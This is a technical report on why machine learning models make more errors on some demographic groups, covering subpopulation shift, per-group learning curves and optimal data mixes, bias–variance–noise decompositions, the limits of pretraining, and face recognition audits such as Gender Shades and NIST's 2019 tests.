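# How skewed pretraining data leads to unequal performance across demographic groups

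## How training data can differ from the people a model serves

Machine learning models often make more errors on some demographic groups than on others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) that the rate at which face recognition software mistakes two strangers for the same person often differs between groups by a factor of ten or more. Several causes can produce this pattern. A common and plausible explanation is that the training data contains few examples from some groups, so the model learns less about them. Many people gave this explanation in 2020, when PULSE, a program that turns blurred portraits into sharp ones, rendered a blurred photo of Barack Obama as a white man.

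### From training to use

Developers usually build a model in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for today's general-purpose systems. In pretraining, they feed the model a huge and varied collection of text, images or sound. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, and over weeks or months the model learns general features such as edges, faces or word associations. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as reading radiological images. At deployment, people start to use the system, and the inputs they give it are the deployment data.

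Demographic skew can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that image models can inherit biases from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them. Skewed pretraining data therefore does not by itself determine how the finished model will behave.

### What a change of mix does

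Distribution shift is any statistical difference between the training data and the deployment data. In subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in both, but in different proportions. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives the example of a rural clinic and a general hospital, which can see quite different mixes of patients. The definition makes the strong assumption that nothing changes within each group, so patients from group B at the clinic are statistically like patients from group B at the hospital, and only their share differs.

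Under that assumption a model's overall error is a weighted average of its errors on the groups. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives the formula for two groups, which in words is:

overall error = (share of A × error on A) + (share of B × error on B)

Suppose a model errs on 2% of inputs from group A and 12% of inputs from group B. Its developers test it on a sample that is 95% A and 5% B and measure an error rate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%. The model then goes into use in a town where the two groups are equally common, and its error rate there is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%. The model has not changed, and the group gap, meaning the difference between its two error rates, is 10 percentage points in both the test and the town.

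In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) prove how much a fixed model's overall error can change when the mix of groups changes. With two groups, the change in error equals the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' errors, which here is 0.45 × 10, or 4.5 points. With more groups, the change is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in share, multiplied by the difference between the worst and best group's error. If a model is equally accurate on every group, a new mix of the same groups therefore cannot lower its average accuracy.

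Developers could see the gap before deployment by reporting errors for each group, though Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) note in *DSAP* that this is not common practice and becomes unworkable with very many groups. A group's average can also hide poor performance for some of its members. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, examined predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin and found large differences between combinations of age and race that a breakdown by age or race alone did not reveal.

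In the example, changing the mix of groups exposes a gap that the model already had. That gap may have arisen because one group was scarce in the training data. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all training examples, so when 95% of them come from group A, a small improvement on A can outweigh a much larger increase in error on B. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a case in which a misleading feature agrees with the correct answer in one group and contradicts it in the other. They show that if the model does equally well on both groups when they are equally common in training, raising one group's share can widen the gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it.

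They also ran a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that classifies a new case by weighing it against labelled examples. Two majority groups supplied 90% of the examples and two minority groups the rest, while all four were equally common in the test. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but only about 31% on the worst one, probably because the model classified minority cases mostly by their similarity to people in other groups. A typical minority case drew only 23% of its weight from examples of its own group, compared with 97% for a typical majority case. The researchers chose how the simulated groups differed, but the result does show that having few examples of a group can lead to lower accuracy for that group.

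### Four situations that look alike

A group can be scarce in the training data or absent from it. The relationship between the input and the correct answer can also differ for that group, or its inputs can be harder to interpret or of lower quality. People often call all of these problems "unrepresentative data", but collecting more examples from the group would fix only part of what is wrong.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is error that comes from learning from one limited sample rather than another. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that remains because this type of model cannot fit the group well. Noise is error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. As the number of examples n from a group grows, the group's error tends to follow a curve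 of the form a·n^(−b) + d. More data shrinks the first term, which is mostly variance, but does not change d.

Scarcity mainly increases that first term, so more data is most likely to help when data is scarce, though the gains shrink as the curve flattens.

The effect of leaving a group out of the training data entirely is harder to predict. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate problem, because a model trained without examples of a group must rely on features learned from other groups, which only sometimes carry over. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained a face detector, which only has to find the faces in a picture, and removed one ethnic group at a time from its training set, keeping the number of training images and the test set the same. Without Black faces in training, the detector found 83.5% of the Black faces in the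 test set, against 85.7% and 86.5% when Asian or Indian faces were removed instead. Removing Asian faces did not visibly harm detection of Asian faces (92.0%, against 91.1% and 90.8% when another group was removed), and the same was true of Indian faces. Adding examples of an absent group can therefore help, but how much depends on the group and the task.

In the same experiment, white faces made up about 71% of the dataset and each of the other three groups roughly a tenth, yet the detector found Black faces less often than Asian or Indian ones when all three were in the training set. The number of faces from each group does not alone explain that gap. The differences are small, though, and a single annotator assigned the ethnic labels by eye.

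When the relation between input and answer differs between two groups, they need different rules. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes how doctors may diagnose one group later, so that the same disease looks more advanced on that group's chest X-rays. As Jones and Glocker (2025) explain in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, more data helps if the input reveals which group a person belongs to, because the model can then learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, the model must apply one blended rule to everybody, weighted by how common each group is. Extra examples from group B then shift the rule towards B and away from A. It is better to add a measurement that distinguishes one group's cases from the other's.

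Wrong labels can produce a false difference of this kind. Jones and Glocker marked 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in several medical image datasets, then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the original ones. When the images gave little sign of the group, there was no significant loss of accuracy, apparently because the mislabelled group benefited from the correct rule learned on the other group. When the images clearly revealed the group, as chest X-rays do, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. Collecting more images with the same labelling errors would only reinforce the mistake.

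More data cannot fully make up for poor inputs. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) prove that a performance gap between groups can appear even with unlimited data for both groups and equal measurement noise for every person. In linear regression, noise flattens the fitted line and pulls predictions towards the population average, which distorts the results for a group whose own average is far from it. Added noise widened the gap in real data on school students and on crime in US communities, where the groups had different distributions, but not in data on law students, where the groups were similar. More photos of a group might still help a model handle dim or blurred pictures, but they cannot restore detail the camera never recorded.

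### Accuracy and association

A group gap is a difference in error rates between groups, while an association bias is a tendency to link a group with an attribute, such as men with an occupation. An association bias can arise even when a dataset has many examples of every group. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give the example of facial expression datasets, where women are often over-represented among the happy faces and under-represented among the angry ones. A developer could make such a dataset half women without changing that pattern.

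The two problems overlap because a learned association can cause errors. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one model to classify gender and three others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 images to recognize 11 attributes of faces. The gender-trained model showed no more bias than the others on seven attributes. On the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes, it had a larger gap between women and men in false positives (reporting an attribute that was not there). The useful remedy was to change how often gender and attribute occurred together in the fine-tuning data, which simply adding more people of either gender would not have done.

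### The causal claim and its rivals

This report examines the claim that models are less accurate on some groups because those groups are scarce in the training data, especially the pretraining data. If the claim is correct, the gap in accuracy would have been smaller had the model learned from more of a group's examples. There are at least four other possible explanations for the gap, and any of them may hold alongside this one.

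The first difference is in camera and image quality. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) narrowed a face recognition gap between two demographic groups by roughly 30 to 58% by controlling how brightly and evenly faces were lit, without changing the training data. Much of the gap remained unexplained.

The choice of algorithm also matters, since one type of model may suit one group better than another. In commercial products, the algorithm's effect is hard to separate from that of the training data, because developers use different algorithms and different data. Grother and colleagues report that some algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, while many others had high ones. Training on more East Asian faces would explain this, but other differences in design might too.

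Another possible explanation for unequal error rates is the threshold a system uses to declare a match. A face recognition system gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above the threshold. If pairs of strangers in one group tend to score higher, a single threshold will produce more false matches in that group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that real deployments need one threshold, while most studies still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, which can hide the problem. However, scarce training data might still explain why the scores differ between groups in the first place.

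Poor labeling is the last alternative explanation for unequal performance, since careless annotation of one group's data can harm both a model's training and the test used to evaluate it.

Researchers can use statistical theory to show that scarce data is enough to create a gap under stated assumptions, but not how much of an observed gap it accounts for. An audit of finished systems can establish that a gap exists and how large it is, but it rarely identifies the cause. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that NIST, the US standards agency that ran the 2019 face recognition tests, said it had not analyzed cause and effect. A gap in an audit also doesn't always mean that somebody could have built a better model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues,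 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently on groups whose data differ. A single striking failure, such as the Obama portrait, proves that something can go wrong but is compatible with nearly all of the rival explanations.

Retraining experiments come closest to a direct test of whether the mix of training data causes a performance gap between groups. Researchers change only the share of training examples from each group, keeping the algorithm, test images, threshold and labelling method fixed, and measure whether the gap changes. If the total number of examples stays the same, adding examples from one group means removing examples from another, so the gap may narrow partly because the model gets worse for the group it had served well.

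## What statistical theory predicts for a group with few training examples

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) proposed a formula for how each group's error depends on the size and mix of the training set. It extends Chen and colleagues' learning curve with a term for what the model learns from other groups' data.

### A formula for each group's error

For a group g with n_g examples in a training set of n examples, the formula is:

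error on g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

The own-group term, σ_g² · n_g^(−p), is error that only examples from the group can reduce. The constant σ_g² scales the term, and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks. Doubling the group's examples halves this term if p = 1 and cuts it by about 29% if p = 0.5. The shared term, τ_g² · n^(−q), shrinks as the whole training set grows, whichever group the new examples come from. The floor, δ_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

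Two extreme cases show what the terms mean. If developers train a separate model for each group, one group's data cannot help another, so τ_g is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task and the model does not use it, an example from any group is equally useful, so σ_g is zero and the mix of groups does not matter.

Rolf and colleagues also analyze an intermediate case, a linear regression in which the features affect the outcome in the same way in both groups but each group has its own baseline. Everyone's data helps to estimate the shared effects, and only the baseline has to be estimated from the group's own data. Scarcity therefore does much less harm when groups have most of the task in common. The group's expected squared error is roughly σ²(1 + 1/n_g + d/n), where σ² is the noise variance, n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total number of examples,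 and d is the number of features. With 10,000 examples in total and 100 features, d/n is 0.01, so the group's own scarcity becomes the larger problem only when it has fewer than about 100 examples.

Skewed data does more harm when the groups have little in common. Suppose that each group's error depends only on its own number of training examples, n_g, and equals 1/√n_g. If a training set has 9,500 examples from group A and 500 from group B, the errors are about 1.0% on A and 4.5% on B. With 5,000 examples from each group, both errors are about 1.4%. Balancing the data raises A's error by 0.4 percentage points and lowers B's by 3.1, because additional examples reduce error much more when a group has few.

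Collecting ten times as much data in the original 95/5 mix would also reduce the errors, to about 0.3% for A and 1.4% for B, and narrow the gap from 3.4 points to 1.1. But B's error would still be more than four times A's, and under this formula that would be true for a dataset of any size.

Suppose group B also has an error floor of 2 points, perhaps because its photos are of lower quality. With the 95/5 split, the errors are 1.0% for A and 6.5% for B. With an equal split, they are 1.4% and 3.4%. Balancing removes the part of the gap caused by scarcity and leaves the 2 points. Developers could equalize the errors at about 3.1% by giving A only about 1,070 of the 10,000 examples. Compared with the equal split, this would lower B's error by only 0.3 points and more than double A's.

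### The mix that minimizes average error

The best mix for average accuracy depends on how common each group is in the population that the model will serve. Write γ_g for group g's share of that population and α_g for its allocation, its share of the training data. If all groups have the same exponent p, the allocation that minimizes the population's average error is:

α_g = (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all groups

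At the best mix, replacing an example from one group with one from another cannot lower the average, so one more example from any group must bring the same benefit. For group g, that benefit is proportional to γ_g · σ_g² / α_g^(p+1), and setting it equal across groups gives the formula.

For a population that is 90% majority and 10% minority, with equal constants and p = 1, the exponent 1/(p+1) is 1/2, so the minority's allocation is √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316 / 1.265, or 25%. The table compares this allocation with two more familiar ones. Its errors include only the own-group term and are scaled so that a group supplying the whole training set would have an error of 1.

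| Minority share of training data | Error on minority | Error on majority | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the population) | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% (the formula's answer) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% (equal shares) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

So a developer who cares only about average accuracy still has a reason to over-represent the minority. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if all groups have the same constants and exponents, any group whose population share is at most 1 divided by the number of groups should get at least its population share of the data. In this example, equal shares of the training data would minimize average error only if the minority's constant σ² were nine times the majority's.

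The allocation formula leaves out the floors and the shared term because changing the mix does not affect them. It also does not account for the gap between groups. In the table, the mix that minimizes average error leaves the minority with three times the majority's error.

### Fitting the formula to real data

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, each divided into two groups:

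- **CIFAR-4:** small photos of planes, cars, birds and horses. The model decides whether the subject travels by air or land, and the groups are animals and vehicles.
- **ISIC:** photos of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant. The groups are patients aged 55 and over and younger patients.
- **Goodreads:** book reviews, from which the model predicts the star rating. The groups are history and fantasy books.
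- **Mooc:** records of students on online courses. The model predicts who earned a certificate, and the groups are students with at most secondary education and those with more.
- **Adult:** US census records, from which the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The groups are women and men.

They varied the mix and the size of the training set, retrained the models, and fitted the formula with separate exponents for each group. The fitted values below are comparable only within a dataset, because the measure of error differs between datasets.

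| Dataset and group | σ | p | τ | q | Floor δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | ≈0 | – | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-4, vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | ≈0 | – | 0.001 |
| ISIC, 55 and over | 0.61 | 0.20 | ≈0 | – | ≈0 |
| ISIC, under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | ≈0 |
| Goodreads, history | 0.16 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Goodreads, fantasy | 0.62 | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 | ≈0 |
| Mooc, secondary or less | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | ≈0 |
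| Mooc, more than secondary | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.54 | 0.61 | ≈0 |
| Adult, women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | ≈0 |
| Adult, men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

In CIFAR-4, a group's error depends almost entirely on how many examples that group has, with exponents close to the 0.5 in the worked example. In Mooc and Adult, the total amount of data matters more, provided each group has at least 50 examples. A shortage of examples therefore explains a gap much better in some tasks than in others.

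Average error was mostly flat. In CIFAR-4 it rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and in ISIC only when older patients made up less than 20%. Outside those ranges, the errors of individual groups could change considerably while the average barely moved.

The experiments also included reweighting, which counts errors on scarce groups more heavily, and, on the two image tasks, group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. Both helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training data, and helped less as the mix of groups approached the best one. Neither worked as well as training on a good mix. Reweighting made little difference on Mooc and Adult, and it increased the error on Goodreads.

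The individual fitted values are less reliable than these broad patterns. For fantasy reviews, σ is estimated at 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69, and the floor at roughly zero with a standard deviation of 0.72. The own-group term has an exponent of 0.02, so a thousand times more fantasy reviews would shrink it by only 13%, which makes it hard to distinguish from a floor in practice. The distinction matters because more data from the group can remove the own-group term but not the floor.

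In a simulated data collection, Rolf and colleagues took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the curves, and used them to choose a larger training set's mix of genres, aiming to minimize error on the worse-served one. On average, the chosen mix did better than equal shares or the population's own mix. But the recommendations could be very uncertain. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000. In hindsight, the best share was between 1% and 7%.

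The formula also assumes that more data never hurts, which is not always true. SONIC, one of the studies in the ISIC archive, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Removing them raised performance on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one.

The results from both image tasks are also limited as evidence about pretraining. The researchers started from a pretrained network and varied only the fine-tuning data, so the results show how much the mix matters during fine-tuning.

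### Which part of a gap more data can close

The floor in these curves combines bias and noise, which have different remedies. To separate bias, noise and variance, Chen and colleagues imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For any given person, variance is how often individual models' predictions differ from the models' majority vote, and bias is the error of that vote relative to the best possible prediction.

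Chen and colleagues prove that the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here N, B and V are each group's average noise, bias and variance, adjusted for yes-or-no predictions. For example, if the majority vote is wrong about someone, a model that departs from it is right, so variance lowers the error. The differences between groups in these three terms can cancel if they have opposite signs. If a scarce group has high variance but is also easier to predict, an audit could find no gap.

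More examples mainly reduce variance. Reducing a difference in bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing a difference in noise takes new measurements. If the noise differs between groups, a model without new information can have equal expected errors only by making worse predictions than the best possible ones for at least one group. In the worked example, cutting A's data closed the gap by increasing A's variance, which made the predictions for A worse.

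Three of their case studies had different results, and the clearest support for collecting more data came from a set of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were about books by women. A model that predicted ratings from the text had a mean squared error of 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted error floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. The researchers also ran a test in which they kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. The tiny floors are hard to believe, since they imply that a review's words almost completely determine its rating, but the second test does not depend on them.

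More data only partly helped with income prediction on the same census data that Rolf and colleagues later used. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between women and men in false negatives (high earners whom the model classified as low earners) shrank by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, and the researchers suggest that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help. Scarcity also doesn't explain the difference in overall error rates, since the model had a lower error rate for women even though they make up only a third of the dataset. Estimated noise was higher for men, which is consistent with the higher floor that Rolf and colleagues found for them.

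The evidence that a shortage of training examples raises a group's error rate was weakest in a study of intensive care. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, 71% of them white. The model had its lowest error on Hispanic patients, who were 3% of the sample. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that more notes would not help. The researchers recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed patient histories instead.

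Developers cannot easily measure how much of a gap is noise. When Chen and colleagues simulated data with a known noise level, curves fitted to smaller samples gave poor estimates of that level. Comparing models is safer because noise does not depend on the model and so cancels out.

### When a group's share makes no difference

Neither decomposition explains why the mix matters much more in one dataset than in another. To find out why, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*) trained models on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned each on eleven mixes, from 0% to 100% of a given group, keeping the number of examples fixed. They tried to fit power-law curves like those of Rolf and colleagues, but the fits were unstable, so they used straight lines instead.

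The results varied widely. A model for reading chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. A model for classifying skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data contained no images from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the pretraining data nor low initial accuracy on the group predicted whether it would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. For example, patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the pretraining X-rays, yet the model's loss on them did not fall when their share of the fine-tuning data rose.

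The difference between the pretrained model's internal representations of the groups did predict the benefit. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses that list to produce an answer. Alloula and colleagues compared the representations of two groups among inputs with the same correct answer. They measured the difference between the two distributions of representations by total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

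Suppose this distance is at most ε, and developers train two last layers on different mixes of the groups. Alloula and colleagues prove that:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With an ε of 0.02 and a half-point change in overall accuracy, no group's accuracy can differ by more than 4.5 points between the two models. This is only an upper bound, so the mix may have little effect even when the distance is large.

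An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the idea. A model had to classify red and green digits as odd or even. Color is irrelevant to this task, and the model represented red and green digits almost identically. It worked equally well on green digits when fine-tuned only on red ones. Its representations of high and low digits differed more, and its accuracy on either group fell sharply when that group was scarce in the fine-tuning data. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, σ was close to zero for color and well above zero for whether a digit was high or low.

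Alloula and colleagues then fine-tuned two large radiology models, each pretrained on over a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. They caution that their groups were coarse, so a model's performance may not depend on the overall share of white patients but still depend on the share of a particular ethnic group.

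These results do not show that scarcity in pretraining is harmless. In the main experiments, the pretraining data was a random sample of the same dataset, so a group with no fine-tuning examples had usually still appeared in pretraining. When the researchers retrained the whole network or trained one from scratch, the mix of groups affected the loss up to ten times as much as when they retrained only the last layer.

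### What pretraining can repair

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examines when pretraining on a huge dataset can make up for a skewed fine-tuning dataset. Its theorem concerns logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to choose between two answers. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them until the error on the fine-tuning data is as low as possible.

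Each adjustment is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning inputs. If a feature is zero in every one of those inputs, its weight never changes. More generally, the fine-tuning data fixes the weights in every direction in which its inputs vary, and leaves the rest as they were:

final weights = weights set by the fine-tuning data + the part of the starting weights that the fine-tuning data cannot affect

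So pretraining affects how the finished model treats an input only if that input is not a combination of the fine-tuning inputs. The theorem assumes that the fine-tuning data does not vary in every direction and that a lowest possible error exists. It does not cover deep networks, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran experiments to test the idea on them.

They distinguish two types of distribution shift. In an in-support shift, every input the model receives in use could plausibly have appeared in the fine-tuning data, though perhaps rarely. In an out-of-support shift, some inputs could not have, as when a model trained on daytime photos is used on nighttime photos. They measure the benefit of pretraining by effective robustness, which is how much better a pretrained model does on the new data than one would expect from models without pretraining that are equally accurate on the original data.

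The tests used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To create in-support shifts, the researchers either gave half the training images a color tint that matched the category and then made the tints random, or reversed which categories were common and which were rare. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either change. To create out-of-support shifts, the researchers added tints that had not appeared in training or turned the images upside down. Pretraining helped substantially with these shifts.

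Results were similar on existing variants of ImageNet. The researchers compared 55 pretrained models with 78 models trained only on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs, the best pretrained model had an effective robustness of 1.8 percentage points, even though the largest pretrained model had learned from 2 billion image-text pairs. On sketches of the same categories, some pretrained models did much better than expected. The gains were larger on sketches that looked unlike ImageNet photos than on sketches that could have passed for them, though only 162 of the roughly 51,000 sketches were that similar to the photos.

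Another experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model trained to recognize blond hair can therefore use gender as a cue, and it then tends to fail on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on image-caption pairs, on the whole dataset. Its worst-group accuracy was hardly better than one would expect without pretraining.

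They then fine-tuned the same model on only 64 images, all of women. Half were original photos, and the other half were copies with the hair edited from blond to non-blond or the reverse. The blond and non-blond images were nearly identical apart from hair color, so no other cue was useful. This model had high overall accuracy and much better worst-group accuracy than the one trained on the full dataset, even though its fine-tuning data contained no men. Models trained from scratch on edited images needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy, and they generalized less well from women to men. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photos of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

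For a group that is absent from the fine-tuning data, performance depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. CLIP could apply what it learned about women's hair to men, presumably because its pretraining data included many images of men. A model whose pretraining data also lacked the group would have learned less that it could apply to that group. Pretraining can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a model pretrained on ImageNet remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a task that did not involve them.

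When a misleading cue affects a group, as gender did for blond men, more pretraining data is unlikely to help while the cue still predicts the answer in the fine-tuning data. Developers need to change how often the cue and the answer occur together in that data, as Wang and Russakovsky did in their experiment.

A group with only a few fine-tuning examples falls between these cases. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues raised the share of images with a category-specific tint from 50% to 90%, pretraining began to help a little, probably because pretrained models could learn more from the few exceptions. Effective robustness also excludes any benefit that accompanies higher accuracy on the original data. Pretraining may therefore reduce a scarce group's errors even in tests where effective robustness was close to zero, but mostly by making the model more accurate overall.

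## Error rates measured in face recognition systems

The models in the previous section mostly sorted inputs into fixed categories or predicted a number. A face recognition system has to tell apart people who usually weren't in its training data, so a shortage of training examples affects its errors differently.

### From photos to a match

A face recognition system first finds the face in a photo. A neural network then turns the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what is distinctive about it. To compare two photos, the system calculates a similarity score, which measures how alike their vectors are, and checks that score against its threshold.

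As Grother and colleagues explain, developers train the network on photos labelled by person. The network should learn to give similar vectors to photos of the same person and dissimilar vectors to photos of different people. If the training data includes few people from a group, the network has less opportunity to learn which features distinguish the group's members from each other, and it may give many of them similar vectors. Pairs of photos showing different people from that group will then tend to have higher similarity scores, which are called impostor scores.

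Even a small rise in impostor scores can cause many more false matches. Suppose group A's impostor scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.575. About one pair of strangers in a million will be falsely matched. If group B's scores have the same spread but a mean of 0.15, about eleven pairs in a million will be. The rate rises steeply because the threshold is far out in the tail of the curve.

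The same shift has a smaller effect on false non-matches, which are more common. If 1% of same-person pairs in group A score below the threshold, and group B's same-person scores are also half a standard deviation higher, then B's false non-match rate is about 0.2%. Group B therefore gets more false matches but fewer false non-matches. Grother and colleagues cite a study by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators that found this pattern in mugshots of African Americans, compared with those of white Americans. If only the impostor scores rise, the group gets more false matches with no drop in false non-matches.

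A group can also be scarce in the photos that developers use to choose the threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that buyers often adopt the threshold their supplier recommends, which suppliers base on internal trials. If those trials include few people from a group with high impostor scores, the system will produce more false matches in use than the buyer expects. This could happen even if the training data was balanced.

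### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The best-known audit of face analysis software, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested gender classification, not face recognition. It used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a person's gender from a single photo. Across the three products, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

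Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Megvii and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

Because the photos and the task had not changed, these improvements show that most of the original gap was avoidable, but not how much of it came from the training data. Microsoft, for example, said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier. The companies also knew which test they had failed and may have focused on improving their scores on it.

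Grother and colleagues object that many people cited gender classification results as evidence against face recognition. A gender classifier chooses between two categories it learned in training, while a recognition system compares two vectors, each computed from a face image. A company's product could do badly at one task and well at the other.

### NIST's 2019 tests

Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos, all from US government files, were mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other photos they used country of birth and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

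False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photos, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rate.

Most algorithms also produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men, and more for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults. Children and elderly people may well be scarce in training data, but scarcity is a less obvious explanation for the gap between women and men, unless developers' photo collections contain far fewer women.

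Measured error rates also depend on how researchers pair the photos. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as strangers paired at random. A developer who tests only random pairs could therefore greatly underestimate the false match rate within a demographic group.

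### Photo quality and missed matches

Poor photos are a major cause of false non-matches, and they can affect some groups more than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's current page on these gaps, gives the example of a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin. A camera at a fixed height may also photograph very tall or short people at an angle.

The 2019 results fit this explanation. In the mugshots, which police take with equipment designed to photograph people of every race well, Black people had the lowest false non-match rate. In the border photos, which often fall short of quality standards, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. The same algorithms were tested on both sets of photos, so their training data cannot explain why the order changed.

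However, the two sets of photos show different populations, and the mugshot result may partly reflect the time between a person's photos, since aging makes matches harder. In the high-quality application photos, false non-matches were so rare that Grother and colleagues found it difficult to measure differences between groups.

Automatic quality checks may not catch the photos that cause errors. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency found in tests that a poor quality score does not always predict a failed match.

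The gap in false matches between demographic groups also appears in good photos, so poor photo quality cannot explain most of it. NIST also reports that poor quality can widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm.

### The reversal for East Asian faces

In NIST's tests, several Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This is the strongest hint in the tests that training data matters. NIST reported that algorithms developed in the US had similarly high false match rates for Asian, African American and native groups.

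Comparing algorithms from different developers is a rough natural experiment. Every algorithm processed the same photos, so neither the cameras nor labeling errors can explain why the groups' error rates ranked differently from one developer to another. Chinese algorithms did not show the elevated error rates on East Asian faces that other algorithms did, which suggests that those faces are not inherently harder to tell apart. Differences in the demographic mix of the training data are a plausible cause.

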